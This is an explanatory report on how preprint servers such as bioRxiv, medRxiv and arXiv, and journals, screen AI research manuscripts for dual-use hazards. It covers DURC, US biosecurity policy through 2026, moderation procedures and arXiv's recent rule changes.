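# Hazard screening of AI manuscripts by preprint servers and journals

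## What hazard screening means and where an AI manuscript can meet it

Hazard screening is the practice of checking a research manuscript for information that others could use to cause serious harm. It developed in the life sciences, where the main worry was experiments on dangerous microbes. Screeners now also receive artificial intelligence papers about software that designs proteins, finds security flaws in computer systems or recognises people in a crowd. Someone with no laboratory experience may have written such a paper, and readers can often download the software along with the text.

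Some organisations check their own papers for hazards before anyone outside sees them, which is called internal review. The reviewers can miss a hazard, or managers can publish despite a warning. The only remaining checks before publication are then those made by venues, which are the preprint servers, journals and conferences that make papers public and are independent of the authors. A preprint is a complete manuscript that its authors post publicly before, or without, peer review. A preprint server's check before posting is called moderation. Most machine learning results appear first on arXiv, a preprint server that lists no hazard criterion, so it is unclear whether outside checks can catch what internal review missed.

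### Dual use, DURC and information hazards

Dual-use research is done for a good purpose but has results that others could use to do harm. Read loosely, this covers a great deal of science, including work on better microscopes. US officials therefore defined a narrower class, dual-use research of concern (DURC), which would not include the microscope work. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces this class to a 2004 National Research Council report, usually called the Fink Report, which recommended review of "experiments of concern"; a federal advisory board later helped to formalise the DURC label. The 2012 federal definition, which the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR) reproduces in its *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, limits DURC to life-science research that one can reasonably expect to yield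 knowledge, products or technologies that could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat.

An information hazard, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk that arises from the spread of true information in any field. A laboratory can carry out DURC behind good containment and create an information hazard only when it publishes. A review article that gathers scattered facts can be an information hazard even if its author did no experiments. DURC guidance was written with laboratory work in mind, but scientists and officials have also used it to decide which findings to share publicly, as Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. They think AI models with biological capabilities need the same kind of judgement.

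The word "true" in the definition causes practical trouble, because a screener cannot judge how hazardous a method is without knowing whether it works. AI manuscripts often contain only computer results. Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, analysed interviews from mid-2024 with 20 researchers, 19 of them academic virologists. Most said they would want laboratory data before believing that an AI model could design a novel pathogen, and none suggested that computer results alone would be enough.

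### Checks that look similar

People often confuse hazard screening with several other checks that take place at about the same time. Peer reviewers, for example, judge whether work is sound, new and important. Sound work isn't necessarily safe, since a harmful method is more dangerous if it works. The two jobs can also conflict, because a peer reviewer may ask for more detail so that others can repeat an experiment, and a hazard screener might want that same detail removed.

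Plagiarism software compares a manuscript's wording with published text. Rules on AI-written text concern who or what wrote the sentences, and whether the authors disclosed it. Authorship doesn't determine whether a paper is hazardous, since a chatbot can draft a harmless survey of crop yields and a careful human author can write up a new way of attacking a power grid. Ethics boards for human-subjects research protect the people who take part in a study, whereas hazard screening is meant to protect people who have no connection to it.

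### One manuscript from draft to public

A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological material. Suppose a team builds one to redesign the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy, so that patients' immune systems don't attack it. The model has a real medical purpose, but there is also a real concern that the same capability might carry over to a harmful virus. Pannu and colleagues listed AI capabilities of concern in 2025 and counted only one, the design of virus variants that evade immunity, as fully realised and scientifically validated.

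If the team's employer has an internal review, the reviewers can see everything: the draft, the training data, the failed runs and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make it work. They can also run evaluations, which are tests of the model's capabilities, including harmful ones. They can still keep anything hazardous from being released by stopping the paper, cutting it, or publishing it without the model. Nobody later in the process has as much access or as many options. But many manuscripts never get an internal review. University biosafety committees mostly deal with organisms in laboratories, and a team that works only on computers may have no reason to approach one.

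A preprint server's moderators are usually the next people to see the manuscript. They see the text, the figures, any attached files and anything the authors linked to. They do not normally have the model, and they have little time. They can reject the paper, but the authors can still post it on another server or a company website. Once it is posted, readers and search engines copy it.

Conference reviewers and journal editors see a manuscript later but can examine it more thoroughly. They have weeks or months, often receive supplementary files and code, and can question the authors or consult a security specialist. If no preprint exists, they can prevent nearly as much as the internal reviewers could, unless the authors publish elsewhere. Once a preprint is public, they can hold back only what it left out, such as a fuller method or an extra dataset. Many journals also require authors to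 share code so that others can reproduce the results, and this rule may cover the most hazardous part of the work.

Authors can upload code and weights to a public hosting site before, with or after the paper, generally without anyone at the site examining them first. The venue receives at most a link. For many AI papers this release matters more than the text, because people who download a model don't have to build it themselves. Pannu and colleagues expect biological models to let their users shorten or skip slow and expensive laboratory steps. An editor can require authors to withhold the weights as a condition of acceptance, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have already downloaded.

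After that, any remaining barriers are outside publishing. One is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which a user would need to turn many biological designs into physical material. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) mentions a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, asked lawmakers to make such screening mandatory.

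### What a venue can do with a flagged manuscript

A moderator or editor who notices a possible hazard often starts by escalating the manuscript to more senior or more expert reviewers. The venue can then reach one of seven outcomes.

| Outcome | What the public gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Post or publish as submitted | Everything | Depends entirely on the check having been right |
| Ask for changes | A revised paper, perhaps with a vaguer method or a discussion of risks | Authors can refuse and go elsewhere |
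| Redact | The findings without the hazardous details | Experts may work out the missing part, and honest readers cannot repeat the work |
| Move material to managed access | The paper, with data, code or methods only for vetted applicants | Someone has to vet applicants for years |
| Defer until peer review | Nothing for now | Slows down harmless papers too |
| Decline | Nothing from this venue | Another venue may accept the paper |
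| Remove later | Nothing further from this venue | Copies survive, and the removal draws attention to them |

Preprint moderators mostly decide whether to post, defer, decline or remove a manuscript. Redaction and managed access require negotiation with the authors and some knowledge of which details matter, so they suit a journal editor who has months to review a paper better than a moderator with a queue of submissions.

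### The kinds of AI paper at issue

Biosecurity specialists have studied biological design the most, and the gene-therapy model above is an example of it. In chemistry, an example might be a drug-discovery model that predicts which molecules are poisonous so that chemists can avoid them, but that someone else could use to find poisons. A paper on cyber attack methods might describe an AI agent that finds unknown flaws in common software and shows how to exploit them, which helps both those who repair the software and those who attack it. In surveillance, an example is a system that identifies people on camera by their walk when their faces are covered.

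General capability advances are harder to classify. A paper might present a method for training an equally able model at a tenth of the computing cost. The paper mentions no harmful use, but the method would make every use of such models cheaper, including harmful ones. Redaction hardly helps, because the hazardous detail is also the scientific contribution.

Even within biology, a manuscript's text may not make the hazard obvious. Walsh and Gronvall found few AI tools whose outputs would normally fall under DURC oversight. They found many more that developers had built for other purposes, such as predicting protein structures or improving enzymes, but that could in theory be used on pathogens. A screener who searches for the names of dangerous microbes will miss most of these. Pannu and colleagues recommend asking what a model enables its user to do, and looking first at anything that could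 help start a pandemic, because a transmissible agent, unlike a toxin, keeps spreading beyond the people it first reaches. Their advice is for people who evaluate models, but it would serve an editor with little time just as well.

### Why DURC rules miss most of these papers

The US rules focused on pathogens and toxins. According to HHS, the US health department, the 2012 policy applied to 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued in May 2024, was broader but kept the same core. According to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, Category 1, the DURC category, required both a listed agent or toxin and a listed outcome, such as increased transmissibility. Category 2 dealt with pathogens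 that could cause pandemics. The guidance on computational models was voluntary, so institutions could choose whether to oversee them.

Papers on cyber attacks, surveillance and general capability fall outside DURC because they are not life science. Papers on chemical design do too, unless the product is a toxin of biological origin. Otherwise, only papers on biological design have any connection to DURC, and it is weak. Walsh and Gronvall add that DURC oversight covers how scientists apply a technology and does not limit its development or distribution. Publishing an AI paper often means publishing the technology itself.

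The rules were also hard to apply in the setting they were written for. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues convened 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists for two days, and the participants complained that the new policy left key terms undefined and that they could not tell what it covered. A journal editor using the same definitions would have had less training and less time.

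### US policy at the end of 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which instructs OSTP to "revise or replace" the policy within 120 days. Gillum and colleagues, among others, write that the order rescinded the policy, which is stronger than the order's wording, but the practical effect was much the same. On 7 May the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major federal funder of biomedical research, withdrew its notice on how grantees should comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

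The 120 days ran out in early September 2025. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026 and also supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. It no longer has DURC as a category. The new categories are dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society, and international research of concern. Officials replaced the list of agents with a judgement of risk, and they accept that an information hazard can count among the serious consequences. However, the policy still covers only research involving biological agents. Even so, ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, has objected that the categories are broad enough to hamper work on infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function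 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The policy's passage on computation matters most for AI papers. The policy does not ban work done wholly on computers, even when researchers use software to design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" (roughly, a country, institution or person on a US government list) takes part. The rules apply once a research proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that came out of the computer work. So a team that designs a new agent on a computer, publishes the method and stops there has broken no federal funding rule, provided that no entity of concern took part. OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

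The policy also binds only institutions that receive federal funds for life-science research. The government encourages others to adopt equivalent oversight, but an AI company without such funds has no obligation under the policy. Institutions that propose or support federally funded work with gain-of-function potential must set up a review entity of at least five people with life-science expertise. A national board will review the riskiest proposals. Its members must cover fields that include cybersecurity and ethics but not machine learning, though the board may add others.

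Much of this oversight is new or not yet in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept all projects with suspected gain-of-function potential paused until the agency had set its own requirements. Guidance for institutions was due in mid-November 2026, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities.

The policy places no duties on publication outlets. The U.S. Government suggests that outlets "should consider" review procedures for potential gain-of-function research, and that editors "could consider" a stricter review than ordinary peer review for such manuscripts. Authors must describe in their cover letter the precautions they took and whether their institution reviewed the work, but only if the outlet asks.

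## How bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions for public harm

The preprint servers bioRxiv, for biology, and medRxiv, for medicine, check every submission for possible harm to the public before posting it. John Inglis and Richard Sever founded bioRxiv in 2013 at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a US research institute. medRxiv followed in 2019 as a partnership between the laboratory, Yale's medical school and the healthcare publisher BMJ, according to the *About Us* page of openRxiv, the non-profit that now runs both servers. openRxiv launched as an independent organisation in March 2025, as Price reported in *openRxiv Launch to Sustain and Expand Preprint Sharing* (2025).

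openRxiv said that its formation would not change the servers' policies, and the most detailed public account of their screening still dates from June 2022. bioRxiv's list of news posts, which runs to September 2026, has no later entry on the procedure. The workload has grown in the meantime. Stein (2026), in *Preprints as research record*, puts submissions to the two servers at over 6,000 a month, or about 200 a day.

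### From submission to posting at bioRxiv

bioRxiv (2022) divides the process into two stages. In the first, in-house staff with scientific and editorial expertise check that the authors have filled in the form properly, that the manuscript is within scope and that it is a suitable type of article. They turn away narrative reviews, commentaries, opinion pieces and stand-alone laboratory protocols. They accept a paper about a software tool only if it is a research article with data, although the data can be examples of use, the tool's outputs or a reanalysis of older results. Staff also look for photographs of patients and other details that plainly identify someone. Software then compares the text with material already online, to catch plagiarism and papers that have appeared elsewhere.

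bioRxiv made these rules for other reasons, but they do affect hazardous papers. Staff would reject a bare recipe for growing a dangerous microbe because it is a protocol, perhaps before anyone had thought about the danger. The same recipe in the methods section of a full research article would pass this stage. An AI team, for its part, cannot simply announce a new model. It has to show what the model produced, and a hazard screener might most want to remove exactly that part.

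In the second stage, the manuscript goes to an Affiliate, a volunteer who leads a research group. Affiliates mainly consider whether the manuscript presents biological research and whether posting it as a preprint could harm the public. An Affiliate who has doubts about either flags the paper for in-house discussion.

Staff can also escalate a paper earlier. The content team discusses it and, where necessary, brings in the founders, individual Affiliates or outside advisers. They may return the manuscript for the authors to address the concern, or they may decline it. bioRxiv's example of a harmful paper is one whose conclusions could hurt or frighten the public, such as one that disputes the link between tobacco and cancer. The 2022 procedure does not mention dual-use research.

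Screening typically takes 24–48 hours, or longer over a weekend or when a paper needs discussion. Stein more recently put the time from submission to posting at 48–72 hours for preprints generally.

### medRxiv's extra checks and its DURC rule

medRxiv has the same two stages but asks authors for more paperwork. medRxiv (2022) has its staff check that an independent ethics body has approved or exempted the study, that the authors have registered any clinical trial, and that details such as exact ages or travel histories do not identify a patient. Its Affiliates are clinicians and other health professionals. They answer the same question about public harm, and the process typically takes 2–4 days. Here too the example of harm concerns health messages: a paper that might make people less willing to follow critical public health measures.

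medRxiv does name DURC in its FAQ. As that text stood in June 2024, medRxiv told authors that it screened for material that could endanger patients or the public. Such material might include "studies describing dual-use research of concern", as well as work that could undermine accepted advice on infection, immunisation and treatment. medRxiv did not define DURC or list any pathogens. Screeners are therefore free to apply the rule to a computer model, but an author has no reliable way to tell in advance whether a paper falls under it.

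The rule is also on medRxiv, the less relevant server, which takes research on human health and excludes preclinical work. A team that had redesigned a viral shell on a computer would submit to bioRxiv, where the 2022 procedure contains only the general question about harm.

medRxiv accepts manuscripts only in English, and gives the reason plainly: it can screen for inappropriate or dangerous content only in English. Authors who want to share material in another language may link to it elsewhere, which means that readers can reach text that no screener has understood. Neither server has published a similar rule for computer code, though many clinicians would find a few thousand lines of it as hard to assess as a paper in a language they don't read. medRxiv posts supplementary files "as is", on condition that screeners can easily open them. Opening a file of code is of course much easier than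 working out what someone could do with it.

### How many papers the screeners turn away

About 5% of submissions to bioRxiv fail its criteria for posting, according to the server's own 2022 figure. That figure covers every reason for failing, including being outside biology or the wrong type of article. medRxiv's account of its procedure doesn't include a rate.

No public count of dual-use refusals appears to exist for either server. The 5% figure is an upper limit for bioRxiv in 2022, but the true share is probably far lower, since screeners presumably see many more opinion pieces and out-of-scope papers than dangerous ones. Outsiders can't tell whether the servers stop dozens of hazardous manuscripts a year or none, or how many harmless papers they delay.

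The servers have some reason for discretion, because a description of a refused paper could lead readers to the hazard. A yearly total of refusals would reveal very little about the hazards, but it would leave out the papers that screeners missed. Finding those requires examining what the servers have already posted, which researchers have begun to do by running language models over bioRxiv abstracts.

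### Declining a paper until after peer review

When bioRxiv declines a paper for reasons other than scope, it may tell the authors that the work would be better shared after peer review. It does this most often because the findings could harm the public.

Peer review before public release makes good sense for misleading health claims. In late January 2020, bioRxiv posted a preprint that suggested "uncanny" similarities between the new coronavirus and HIV. Other scientists quickly criticised it, and it was withdrawn within 48 hours, but Watson (2022) notes that the withdrawal did little to stop the conspiracy theories the paper had started. Peer reviewers could well have spotted the problem before the public saw the paper.

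Sending a paper to peer review first makes less sense for an information hazard, because the information is true. Peer review reduces the risk only if the journal also screens for hazards, and the authors choose the journal. The delay may still help by giving more people a chance to object before the method is public.

If bioRxiv declines a paper, its authors can also submit it to arXiv, which has a quantitative biology section. medRxiv won't post a manuscript that is already on another server, but this rule doesn't stop authors from posting a paper elsewhere after medRxiv rejects it.

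### Withdrawal, revision and removal

The servers distinguish between withdrawing a posted preprint and removing it, which matters for hazardous work because a withdrawn preprint stays available. Under bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), the server labels the paper "Withdrawn", adds a watermark to the PDF files and shows a statement explaining the reason. Readers can still open the original manuscript through the paper's history. Withdrawal is meant to protect the scientific record and warn people not to rely on flawed results.

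Withdrawing a paper is nearly useless against an information hazard. If an author realised a week after posting that a methods section was dangerous and withdrew the paper, the methods would remain available under a label that might attract attention. Posting a revised version without the dangerous details would not help much either, because medRxiv also keeps the earlier version accessible.

An author who wants a paper taken off the server altogether would need a removal. bioRxiv allows this in very rare cases, for legal problems such as a copyright violation or when information in the article "endangers the public or an individual". medRxiv has said that it has removed papers "for legal or safety reasons" in extremely rare cases, but not how many or whether any involved dual-use research. The safety cases might, for instance, have involved a patient whom readers could identify.

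Removing a paper also doesn't delete existing copies. There may be many, because both servers offer bulk downloads of their full text so researchers can analyse it by computer. Removal is therefore a weak substitute for catching a hazard in the first two days.

### openRxiv's statement of October 2026

The newest wording, in openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), goes further than the 2022 procedures. openRxiv states that "dedicated human experts" screen potential DURC, as well as in silico work (research done on computers) that has potential biosecurity risks. bioRxiv's hazard check now explicitly includes biological AI papers, which US federal policy mostly does not cover. openRxiv has also kept the term DURC, which that policy no longer uses.

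In its statement, openRxiv does not identify the experts or explain what they look for. It is also unclear whether they see every paper that presents a biological model or only those that staff or an Affiliate have flagged. If they see only flagged papers, a non-specialist has to notice a hazard before the experts can assess it.

Staff make all the decisions, with advice from Affiliates and help from several automated tools, and authors can appeal. openRxiv doesn't say whether any of the tools looks for biosecurity risks. Most of the statement deals with other effects of AI, such as fabricated references, mass-produced manuscripts and automated downloads that slow the servers down. For its "responsible screening" policy, openRxiv links to *Pandemic preprints* (2021), a BMJ essay on balancing open sharing against the risk of confusion during a public health emergency, and the main concern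 is again that the public will believe something false.

Before publishing the statement, openRxiv consulted its boards and its working group on in silico research. One of the boards, the Scientific and Medical Advisory Board, chaired by Inglis, advises on content policies and moderation. According to its framework, the full board meets four times a year for an hour. That schedule is reasonable for setting policy, but decisions on difficult papers depend on who is available that week.

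### How a biological AI paper would fare

The gene-therapy model from the previous section redesigns the outer shell of a virus. In-house staff screening the paper would find a complete research article with data, and the plagiarism software would find no copied text. An Affiliate, who might be a cell biologist or a geneticist, would agree that the paper is biology and then have to decide whether posting it could harm the public. The stated purpose is medical, the virus is one that doctors already use, and the text names no dangerous pathogen. Unless the Affiliate happened to know that the same method might work on a harmful virus, the paper could be online within two days.

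Affiliates, who have scientific training, answer a question broad enough to cover hazards that no list anticipated, and they do so before the public sees the paper. A virologist who has followed the debate about AI and biological design might well stop a manuscript that a keyword search would pass. But the servers publish no checklist to help Affiliates without that background, and the examples in the servers' procedures would prepare them to notice alarming conclusions. A dangerous AI paper may have dull conclusions, such as a modest improvement over earlier models on a standard test.

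Walsh and Gronvall found scepticism about computer results among virologists, which could also weaken the screening. An Affiliate who shared it might treat a paper without experiments as speculative and therefore harmless. That judgement would often be right, but if it was wrong, the preprint would already have given other people the method to test.

Neither server's procedure mentions following links to code or weights on other sites, and an Affiliate could hardly evaluate a model in the time available. openRxiv plans to link this material more closely to preprints. Stein describes a future in which authors connect their preprints to data, code and protocols, and both people and machines can reuse all of it. Screeners would check a preprint before it entered this collection, but it is unclear whether they would examine the linked code or only the manuscript. If they examined only the manuscript,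 hazardous code would become easier to find and run, but no more likely to have been checked.

The servers could get more help from authors. Sever and Teal (2026), in *Trust Signals and Accountability*, explain that everyone who submits must make formal declarations, including that they understand that providing false information is a serious ethical breach. medRxiv also asks for trial numbers and the names of the ethics bodies that approved the work. Neither server's published procedure includes a question about possible misuse, or about whether the authors' employer reviewed the paper for hazards. Adding one would take little effort. Some authors might lie, but honest authors who had never considered the matter would have to think about it, and screeners would learn which papers had received no internal review.

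openRxiv does require each author to give an affiliation, partly so that it has an institution to which it can refer allegations of misconduct. For fraud or a dispute over authorship this is sensible, because the institution has the records and the authority to investigate. It works less well for hazards. If a company's own reviewers missed a danger, or its managers overruled them, a referral would take the question back to the organisation that had already got it wrong.

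Screeners may also have less time for each paper if submissions rise and openRxiv doesn't recruit more staff and volunteers. *The NIH and Preprints* (telescoper, 2026), a post on an astrophysics blog, reports that NIH has proposed that all researchers it supports share their results through eligible preprint servers, which include bioRxiv and medRxiv. The blogger welcomes the idea but expects a flood of poor AI-generated papers. openRxiv said in October that AI-assisted submissions were increasing, but that its servers had not yet seen the surge other archives were experiencing. NIH has not yet issued the draft policy for public comment, and it would need to settle what happens when a funder requires a preprint and the server declines to post it for safety reasons.

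This screening applies only to AI papers that count as biology or medicine. A paper about an AI agent that breaks into computer networks would fail the Affiliate's first question, regardless of the answer to the second, and would normally have gone to arXiv in the first place.

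## What arXiv moderators check before posting a paper

arXiv, where the paper on breaking into networks would have gone, began in 1991 on a computer under the desk of the physicist Paul Ginsparg at Los Alamos National Laboratory, when about ten papers a month came in. It now holds about three million, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Cornell University hosted it for 25 years, until it became an independent non-profit in July 2026. arXiv's moderators check whether a submission is a genuine piece of research in a field that arXiv covers. They could refuse a dangerous paper, but arXiv has published no criterion for recognising one and no procedure for dealing with it.

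### From submission to announcement

Anyone submitting to a subject area for the first time needs an endorsement from someone who has written a certain number of recent arXiv papers in that area. Until January 2026, an email address at a university or research institute was generally enough. arXiv asks endorsers to know the person or look at the paper, though not in detail, and to turn away anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field. The requirement keeps out many cranks and spammers, but researchers at AI companies can easily find a colleague to endorse them, and many have posted on arXiv before.

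A detection algorithm then picks out suspect papers, according to *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI* (CERN Courier, 2026). If the algorithm or a moderator flags a submission, arXiv holds it for review and often rejects it. The warning signs the magazine mentions are those of careless AI writing, such as references to papers that don't exist, so a carefully written paper on breaking into networks would show none of them.

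The moderators are volunteers with the highest degree in their field, and each covers particular subjects. They judge a paper's content and category, and can move it to a different category. A moderator might move the network paper from artificial intelligence to cryptography and security. Moderators who understand attacks would then see it, but their task would still be to decide whether it belonged there. Security researchers routinely publish attacks, so these moderators might well take a working attack as a sign of a good paper.

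arXiv makes new papers public from Sunday to Thursday, and warns in *Availability of submissions* that moderation may delay them. The delays can be long. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026), a reporter at the news site 404 Media, that good papers can wait days or weeks because a small group of authors submits so many poor ones. A paper that waits this long has mostly been sitting in a queue, and nobody has necessarily examined it more closely.

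Authors can appeal if arXiv declines their paper. arXiv's guide, *Appealing a moderation decision*, requires them to describe the research, explain why the moderators should reconsider and attach a copy of the paper. A separate group of appellate moderators usually decides within two weeks. arXiv gives no detailed reasons for the decision, and authors cannot appeal again. The chair of the subject section may check whether the moderators followed the procedure, but will very rarely overrule them on content.

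Readers can file a complaint about a posted paper under arXiv's code of conduct. The code covers honesty, professional behaviour and respect for others, but does not cover misuse. A reader who found a dangerous method in a paper would have to argue that its authors had broken the code's general requirement to follow academic standards of ethics.

### The published grounds for declining a paper

arXiv publishes a list of reasons for which it may decline a submission. None of them is that other people could use the work to cause harm.

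| Ground | What arXiv may object to | Likely effect on a hazardous AI paper |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarly standards | Careless preparation, poor references, unprofessional language | None if the authors write well |
| Scholarly interest | Work that is unoriginal, insignificant, plagiarised or false | A new attack that works is original and significant |
| Content type | Course projects, proposals, news and some surveys | May stop bare instructions, but not the same instructions in a research article |
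| Format | Files that break the technical rules | None |
| Images | Obscene, sexualised or violent pictures | None in most cases |
| Use of AI tools | Undisclosed use, or errors that the authors failed to check | Catches careless authors only |
| Subject | Fields that arXiv doesn't cover | None, since arXiv covers AI |
| Duplication | Several similar papers by one author | May merge them into one |
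| Rights | Work that the submitter has no legal right to license | Could matter if an employer owns the paper |
| Submission rate | More than two new papers a month | None, since one paper is enough |

The rule on images comes closest to a hazard rule, because it concerns a paper's effect on people who see it. arXiv warns authors about "Lena", a picture that engineers have long used to test image software and that was cropped from a magazine of female nudes. It gives no similar warning about attack code or designs for toxic molecules.

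arXiv's quality rules may work against safety, as peer review can, because moderators are more likely to reject a vague paper than one with a complete, working method. A journal can add a separate hazard check before it publishes, but arXiv has no such step.

### Discretion, removal and the lack of known cases

arXiv says that its list is not exhaustive and that it may decline work at its "sole discretion". It also reserves the right to remove anything it has posted. So it could refuse the network paper tomorrow without changing a rule, and the authors could do little about it beyond a single appeal. A more precise policy would arguably give it less freedom, because authors could dispute whether their papers met the definition.

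arXiv has not publicly given anyone the job of using this power. At bioRxiv, the scientists who screen papers must at least consider whether posting each one could harm the public. An arXiv moderator who felt uneasy about a paper would have to raise the question unprompted, and arXiv names no specialist who could answer it. arXiv's guidelines for moderators may mention misuse, but they aren't public, so authors can't know what standard they set.

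There appears to be no public case of arXiv refusing or removing a paper because others could misuse it. This is only weak evidence that it has never done so, because moderators keep submissions confidential and authors whose appeals fail get no detailed reasons. An author whose paper arXiv refused as too dangerous might never learn why.

Removals are slightly better documented. arXiv treats posted papers as part of the permanent scholarly record and considers removal requests only if the submitter had no legal right to agree to the licence. It may also withdraw papers that break its policies. By 12 March 2026, it had deleted 156 articles, about one for every 19,000 it had kept, according to its *Monthly Submissions* page. The page doesn't list reasons, but safety deletions would be very rare even if they made up the whole total, which is very unlikely.

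The exception for legal rights could matter if an employee uploaded a paper that their organisation's internal review had blocked. If the organisation owned the copyright, it might be able to have arXiv take the paper down, although people could have copied it by then. An organisation that had not noticed the paper's hazard would have no reason to request its removal.

Authors sometimes bypass their own organisation's checks. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that members of large research collaborations had several times submitted manuscripts without clearing them internally. If such a paper breaks the rules on AI writing, arXiv leaves the collaboration to identify the person responsible and impose the main penalty, though arXiv may also suspend that person. In physics, internal review mostly protects the quality of the results, but at an AI company it may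 be the only hazard check a paper gets. arXiv's published rules don't require authors to show that they have completed this review.

### How many papers the moderators handle

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024 and four times as many as in September 2016, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog. October set another record with 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about seven times what bioRxiv and medRxiv receive together.

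Computer science accounts for roughly 47% of arXiv submissions, though this estimate combines two figures that may not cover exactly the same period. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 computer science papers for the year, excluding 15,395 cross-listed from other fields. arXiv recently reported an average of 24,000 submissions a month across all fields, or about 288,000 a year.

AI papers have increased fastest. Gault writes that computer science submissions have grown sixfold in two years, but Wen Le (闻乐, 2026), a reporter for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that growth only for the artificial intelligence category within computer science. Wen's version is more plausible because arXiv posted 8,432 computer science papers in January 2025, and six times that number would be more than it received in all subjects in September 2026.

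In 2023 arXiv had 205 moderators, who have other jobs, and received about 17,000 submissions a month, or about 85 per moderator. It may have recruited more moderators since, but if the number were the same, the October 2026 total would be more than 200 each. The paid staff grew from 21 in 2023 to nearly 30 in 2026, more slowly than the work. Staff and moderators handled almost 9,000 support tickets arising from the September submissions, compared with 30,000 in all of 2023.

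arXiv does not appear to publish its rejection rate. Sigurðsson says only that the rate has climbed and that the number of papers on hold has climbed faster. Outsiders can't work it out from arXiv's statistics either. The running total on the *Monthly Submissions* page, together with some older articles that arXiv imported, exactly equals the number of articles available to readers, so it seems to leave out everything that the moderators declined. engrXiv (2025), a much smaller server for engineering, reported in its review of the year that it was declining roughly half of its submissions because of a flood of plausible but empty AI-written papers. arXiv's rate could be very different, since it requires endorsements and has far more moderators.

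### The new rules of 2025 and 2026

arXiv has tightened its rules several times since October 2025, each time because of poor papers or the sheer number of them.

arXiv first required peer review for computer science surveys, which review other people's work, and position papers, which argue for a view. Under *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice of 31 October, a journal or conference must have peer-reviewed and accepted such a paper before arXiv will consider it. Authors must supply proof, according to The Decoder, a German AI news site. arXiv explained that it was facing a "flood" of these papers, many written with AI.

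arXiv's rule that computer science surveys and position papers must pass peer review first may delay some hazardous work by accident, such as a survey that gathers scattered attack methods. However, the reviewers may not look for hazards, and the rule doesn't cover new research. Authors can also post their surveys elsewhere. In response to the rule, the Stanford Digital Repository invited Stanford's computer scientists to deposit their surveys and position papers there, where the papers would immediately get a DOI, the permanent identifier used in citations.

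The stricter endorsement rule followed in January 2026. Since February, arXiv has also required a full English version of every paper, where an English abstract used to be enough. Slator, a news site about the translation industry, reports that arXiv wanted to improve moderation and quality control, because its volunteers may not be fluent in every language. Unlike medRxiv, arXiv doesn't seem to have mentioned dangerous content as a reason. The rule may help moderators spot a hazard, but only if they are looking for one.

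In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI-written text that they plainly haven't checked. Typical evidence is an invented reference or a chatbot's instruction to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, their new papers must pass peer review before arXiv will accept them. Sigurðsson says this peer review requirement depends on the reason for the ban and typically ends after three papers.

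It isn't clear how widely arXiv can enforce the bans. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, raised the problem in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). He pointed to a study by Zhenyue Zhao, Ginsparg and others that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. From their estimates, he expects arXiv to post thousands of papers with such references every year, and its staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they punish only a few authors, he argues, the others will have little reason to change.

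Richardson's worry applies even more to hazards. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, and the result is rarely disputed, but experts may well disagree about whether a new method of attack is dangerous enough to withhold, and each could need hours to decide. If arXiv can't deal with all the papers that contain invented references, it would need much more help to judge hazards.

The latest change, which applies to every subject, limits each person to two new submissions per calendar month from 1 October 2026. An older limit of three active submissions at a time, which Wen dates to 2024, remains in force. Wen also reports that a rejected paper counts towards the monthly limit, since moderators have spent time on it. The monthly limit applies to the person who submits and not to every author, so the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take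 turns submitting.

Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions still set a record in October, though they might have risen further without the limit, and one month is too short to judge its effect. If the limit eventually reduces the load, moderators will have more time for each paper, which any hazard check would need. arXiv hasn't said that its improved tools and procedures will screen for misuse.

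### SocArXiv's pause on AI papers

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further than arXiv and temporarily stopped accepting most papers about AI. Its director, Philip Cohen, writes in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* that the pause began in November 2025 and lasted about three months. Moderators rejected papers that proposed or tested AI models or theorized about the future of AI, but accepted some empirical research on AI in society, case by case.

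SocArXiv also wanted the pause to relieve its moderators. It gave them time to write a policy and encouraged people with AI papers to submit them elsewhere. Cohen is happy for work to go to another server if it fits better there, such as aiXiv, which accepts papers produced by language models. SocArXiv doesn't share arXiv's interest in automated detection, and insists that people make the judgements.

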